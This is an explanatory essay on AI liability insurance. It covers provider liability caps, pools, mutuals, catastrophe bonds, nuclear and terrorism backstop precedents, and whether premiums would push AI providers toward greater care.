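OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims. Their contracts limit what they owe for most other losses. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers' terms are comparable.

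Suppose a shop pays $2,000 a month for the model behind its refund chatbot, and a faulty update makes the chatbot promise $100,000 too much in refunds. The shop can recover at most $24,000, a year's fees. It may get nothing, because providers typically don't guarantee how well a model will perform. Large companies could try to negotiate better terms, but CSIS says they often accept the providers' terms because they have few providers to choose from.

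Indemnities can also concentrate losses on the provider. If a court ruling led to copyright suits against 10,000 customers, and each suit cost $50,000 to defend, the provider would owe $500 million. Leung and colleagues think this is why indemnities are narrow, since no provider wants open-ended liability for everything its customers do. But Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public discloses indemnities with no cap, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

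### Limits on one provider's failure

An insurer can sell ordinary AI cover while limiting what it pays for a provider's mistake. The pool in the previous section had 10,000 policies, each paying up to $100,000, and a 1% yearly chance of a shared failure that made 20% of policyholders claim. Covering everything cost $2,695 per policy before expenses.

Suppose each policy pays only $20,000 for a loss caused by a provider's failure, but still $100,000 for any other loss. In a failure year, the 1,900 extra claims cost $38 million instead of $190 million. The premium falls to about $1,340. A shop that loses $100,000 because of the provider must cover the other $80,000 itself.

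Leung and colleagues expect limits like this, or complete exclusions, to be among the first signs that insurers take shared failures seriously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude failures of upstream providers for now. Chubb's exclusion of widespread events already does something similar.

Under these clauses, somebody has to decide for every claim whether the provider or the deployer caused the mistake. The report suggests asking the foundation model the same question the chatbot was asked, but without the deployer's instructions and tools. If the bare model also gets the refund period wrong, the fault is probably the provider's. If it doesn't, an investigator can check the documents the chatbot retrieved and any extra training the deployer gave it. With $80,000 depending on the answer, the insurer and the shop will often disagree, so a good policy would name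 an independent investigator and require the deployer to keep the necessary logs.

### Captives, mutuals and pools

A captive is an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can have tax and regulatory advantages, but on its own it doesn't spread the risk. If a provider puts $1 billion into a captive and then has a $1 billion loss, the provider's corporate group is still $1 billion poorer. The captive would have to buy reinsurance to move some of the loss to another company.

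In a mutual, several businesses own the insurer together, so each helps pay for the others' losses. Leung and colleagues think this could work for groups of businesses that deploy AI in similar ways. The members would pay routine claims from their own pool and buy reinsurance for very large ones. Their risks are easier to price if they use AI in similar ways, but the mutual would be safer if they used different models, so that a fault in one model couldn't affect them all.

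*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a mutual insurer owned by AI providers. Its example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear plant operators. Members of a mutual have a reason to inspect one another and pay for safety research, because they share the cost of accidents.

Suppose five AI providers each put $2 billion into a mutual insurer. It could pay for one $10 billion failure, with $8 billion coming from the other four members. But the payout would empty it, and the surviving members would have to refill it just as customers were losing confidence in AI. Five members are also very few to spread risk across, and rivals may not want to show one another how their models work.

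Insurers could form a pool of their own. Britain's Pool Re began in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. Insurers pass terrorism risks to it, and the British government guarantees that it can pay.

Such a pool would help most if the insurers' customers used different models. Suppose one insurer would owe $400 million if model A failed, and another would owe $400 million if model B failed. If they shared both risks equally, each would owe $200 million after either failure. But if both insurers' customers used model A, the pool would owe $800 million after one failure and would need capital from elsewhere.

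A pool also needs rules about which policies it accepts, or insurers will send it only their worst ones. Requiring each insurer to pass on the same share of all its AI policies would help. Leung and colleagues warn that defining which policies count as AI policies may be hard, since so many businesses now use AI somewhere.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and puts the proceeds in safe assets. Investors receive the interest on those assets plus regular payments from the insurer, and they get their money back when the bonds mature unless the specified disaster happens.

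The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, because they have already put up the money. But if investors want 8% a year on top of the safe interest rate, $100 million of cover costs $8 million a year, even though a 1% annual chance of disaster makes the expected payment only $1 million. A diversified reinsurer can charge less.

In January 2023 the insurer Beazley obtained $45 million of cover from a bond that would pay if a cyber catastrophe cost Beazley more than $300 million. Around the end of that year, Beazley raised another $140 million, and Swiss Re sold a $50 million bond triggered by losses across the insurance industry. Hannover Re's cloud bonds are triggered by the length of an outage instead.

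A bond triggered by the insurer's own claims leaves the insurer with little basis risk, which is the risk that the payout won't match its losses, but investors have to trust the insurer to choose its customers and settle claims carefully. An industry-wide trigger avoids that problem, though an insurer with unusually heavy losses may receive too little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

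Leung and colleagues had found no bond for AI failures by May 2026. They attribute this to the lack of an accepted trigger, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with insured losses. But a trigger can be based on the insurer's own claims, as it is in Beazley's bonds. Investors would still need a credible estimate of how often those claims would be high enough to trigger the bond, which may be the larger obstacle for AI. Some cyber bonds may already cover AI losses that fall under the cyber policies behind them.

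*Underwriting the Agent Economy* casts doubt on the hope that the price of an AI bond would clearly show how likely investors think a disaster is, because providers know much more about their models than investors do. The price would also include whatever investors charged for their ignorance. Somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before the bond could go on sale.

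### How the United States backs nuclear and terrorism insurance

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from an AI catastrophe, but that governments would supply most of the money for larger losses. The United States has two well-known models for this kind of government support.

The first is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear plants at a price their operators could pay. It divides liability for an accident into layers:

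| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, after the accident | $13 billion |
| Third | The federal government | No fixed amount |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives these figures. The amount in the second layer changes with inflation and the number of reactors. The third layer is less certain than the table suggests, because the Act doesn't promise an automatic payment. It caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to decide what further compensation is necessary.

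A strength of the second layer is that nobody has to set its $13 billion aside in advance. Holding that much capital would cost about $1 billion a year at the 8% return used earlier. Instead, each of the roughly 100 reactors would owe about $130 million after a serious accident. According to the report, the scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but no accident has come close to reaching the government's layer. Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

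The other precedent is the federal terrorism insurance program. When insurers restricted terrorism cover after September 11, some borrowers could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, which held up large construction projects. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

Under the terms Congress set in 2019, which run to the end of 2027, the federal terrorism insurance program pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected in the covered lines the year before. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. The program does not cover total losses beyond $100 billion a year.

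Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those lines and owes $1.2 billion after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government pays $800 million.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. The law requires the Treasury to recover some of its payments through surcharges on policyholders, and after smaller events it must recover more than it paid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore overstates the case when it calls the program a straight subsidy, though insurers do get free protection against the largest attacks. The paper also cites evidence that the program has weakened care.

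The program can cover a cyberattack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might pay for one carried out with AI. It wouldn't pay for a provider's faulty update.

### A staged backstop for AI

In the September 2026 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen proposes a federal backstop that Congress would prepare now but put into effect in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first. State and federal officials would then identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would use the database and their findings to decide whether to create a backstop and how large to make it.

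Allen prefers Price-Anderson's layers to the terrorism program because insurers and AI companies would lose their own money before the government paid. CSIS describes a version with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It credits this version to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which labels the proportions in its diagram as illustrative, so the amounts are a starting point for discussion rather than estimates of AI losses.

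The law would also have to specify which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. CSIS cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack as a warning about unclear wording. An AI backstop could lead to many such disputes, since a wrong medical answer might come from a model provider's update, a hospital's instructions or a doctor's misunderstanding.

Allen acknowledges that AI is harder to fit into layers than nuclear power. Reactors are at known sites, and one federal agency supervises them all. AI has tens of thousands of deployers, who use it for very different work. Putting the industry layer on providers would be simpler, but there may be too few of them to share it. If five providers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion. The one that caused the disaster might be unable to pay, and the other four would then owe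 $3.25 billion each.

A backstop could make cover much cheaper. In the previous section's worst case, all 10,000 policyholders claim $100,000 each after a shared failure, and the premium is $9,831. If the government paid everything above $200 million, the insurer would need only $2,695 per policy. The government's expected cost would be 1% of $800 million, or $8 million a year, which is $800 per policy. Even if the government charged that full amount, buyers would pay $3,495, nearly two thirds less.

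Much of the saving comes from not having to hold $800 million in advance, because a government can borrow after the disaster. But taxpayers would bear a risk that private investors would want payment for, so a government that charged only the expected loss would still be partly subsidizing the cover.

Nobody knows the right charge, because no AI event has caused losses on this scale. If the chance of a shared failure were 5% a year instead of 1%, the government's expected cost would be $4,000 per policy, and an $800 charge would cover only a fifth of it. The incident database would help with smaller losses, but several years of reports might still contain no catastrophe. Allen's first stages would give the government better information for designing a backstop, but not enough to determine how large it should be.

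A government backstop can encourage risk-taking even if it never pays out. An insurer that expects the government to cover losses above $200 million has less reason to avoid selling thousands of policies on the same model, and a provider may spend less on preventing disasters. CSIS leaves out these effects when it argues that an unneeded backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. Charging for the backstop and requiring safety measures in return would reduce the problem, but only if the charge rose with the risk.

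Others doubt that AI needs such help. CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyber risk. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Both objections favor waiting for evidence before committing public money, but they are weaker arguments against collecting that evidence.

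In March 2026 four Chinese agencies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. CSIS presents the reserves as a way to speed up adoption. A government may therefore support AI insurance for reasons of industrial policy, even if private insurers could eventually manage without the help.

### How providers cover themselves

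AI model providers have trouble buying enough insurance for their own liabilities. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though Semafor noted that accounts of the amount differed. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, warns investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers reports that the filing also describes rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders. Insurance did not pay the full cost of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

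Companies must list serious risks in such a filing, and their lawyers have good reason to be thorough, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The settlement is better evidence of a gap in cover because it was a real expense.

Anthropic can pay bills of that size itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so the whole settlement would use little more than 1% of that. But Anthropic has other uses for the money, including about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. The money also protects deployers only if Anthropic is legally responsible for their losses. If a shop's contract caps what it can recover at $24,000, that cap still applies however much money the provider has.

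### Would premiums make providers more careful?

Supporters of AI insurance often argue that it would prevent losses as well as pay for them. An insurer with its own money at risk might demand safety tests or charge careless providers more. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for the moral hazard it creates. Trout sees the best opportunities where companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because a disaster would cost more than they own.

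Suppose a provider has $5 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage. A precaution that halves the chance costs $100 million a year. It prevents $250 million of expected damage, but saves the provider only $25 million, since the provider can't lose more than it has. An insurer covering the full $50 billion could offer a discount of up to $250 million, and the provider would take the precaution. With a $300 million policy, the discount would be at most $1.5 million, far too little to change the provider's decision.

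At the amounts reported for OpenAI, premiums alone would therefore give a provider little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The insurer could still refuse cover unless the provider took the precaution, but a provider with plenty of cash might go without insurance.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are skeptical because of what happened in cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of insisting on better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also arguably helped finance the attackers by reimbursing ransom payments. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardized reports of AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect the data.

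Trout accepts that competing insurers can fail in these ways, and doubts that a good system would develop without government action. He proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against a narrow set of catastrophes, ideally through one specialized mutual insurer. Developers could not rely on captive insurers they own alone. A single insurer wouldn't lose customers to a rival with looser safety rules, and it would see every developer's records.

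The cyber evidence is a strong reason not to expect ordinary competition to make AI safer, but it doesn't test Trout's mutual, which would have no competitors. The mutual's rules could still be too lenient, because the companies it inspected would also own it and might prefer rules that let them all release models sooner. Trout works for AIUC but says the company did not fund the paper.

Most of the AI insurance on sale covers deployers, whose premiums affect providers only indirectly. Suppose insurers charge 10,000 deployers an extra $1,000 a year for using a model that fails more often. The deployers pay $10 million a year, and the provider loses money only if some of them switch to another model. If 500 switch, and each had been spending $24,000 a year on the model, the provider loses $12 million in annual revenue. To charge the extra premium, insurers would need enough evidence to tell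 which model fails more often.

Contracts could pass the cost to the provider more directly. A large deployer might require the provider to pay part of the deployer's premium, or to compensate it when an update raises the failure rate. After paying a claim, an insurer may also be able to sue the provider in the deployer's place, but the same 12-month cap would usually apply. Legislators could instead make providers liable for specified catastrophes, much as nuclear law concentrates liability on plant operators. The provider would then bear the cost of a dangerous model directly, either through premiums or by paying the losses itself.
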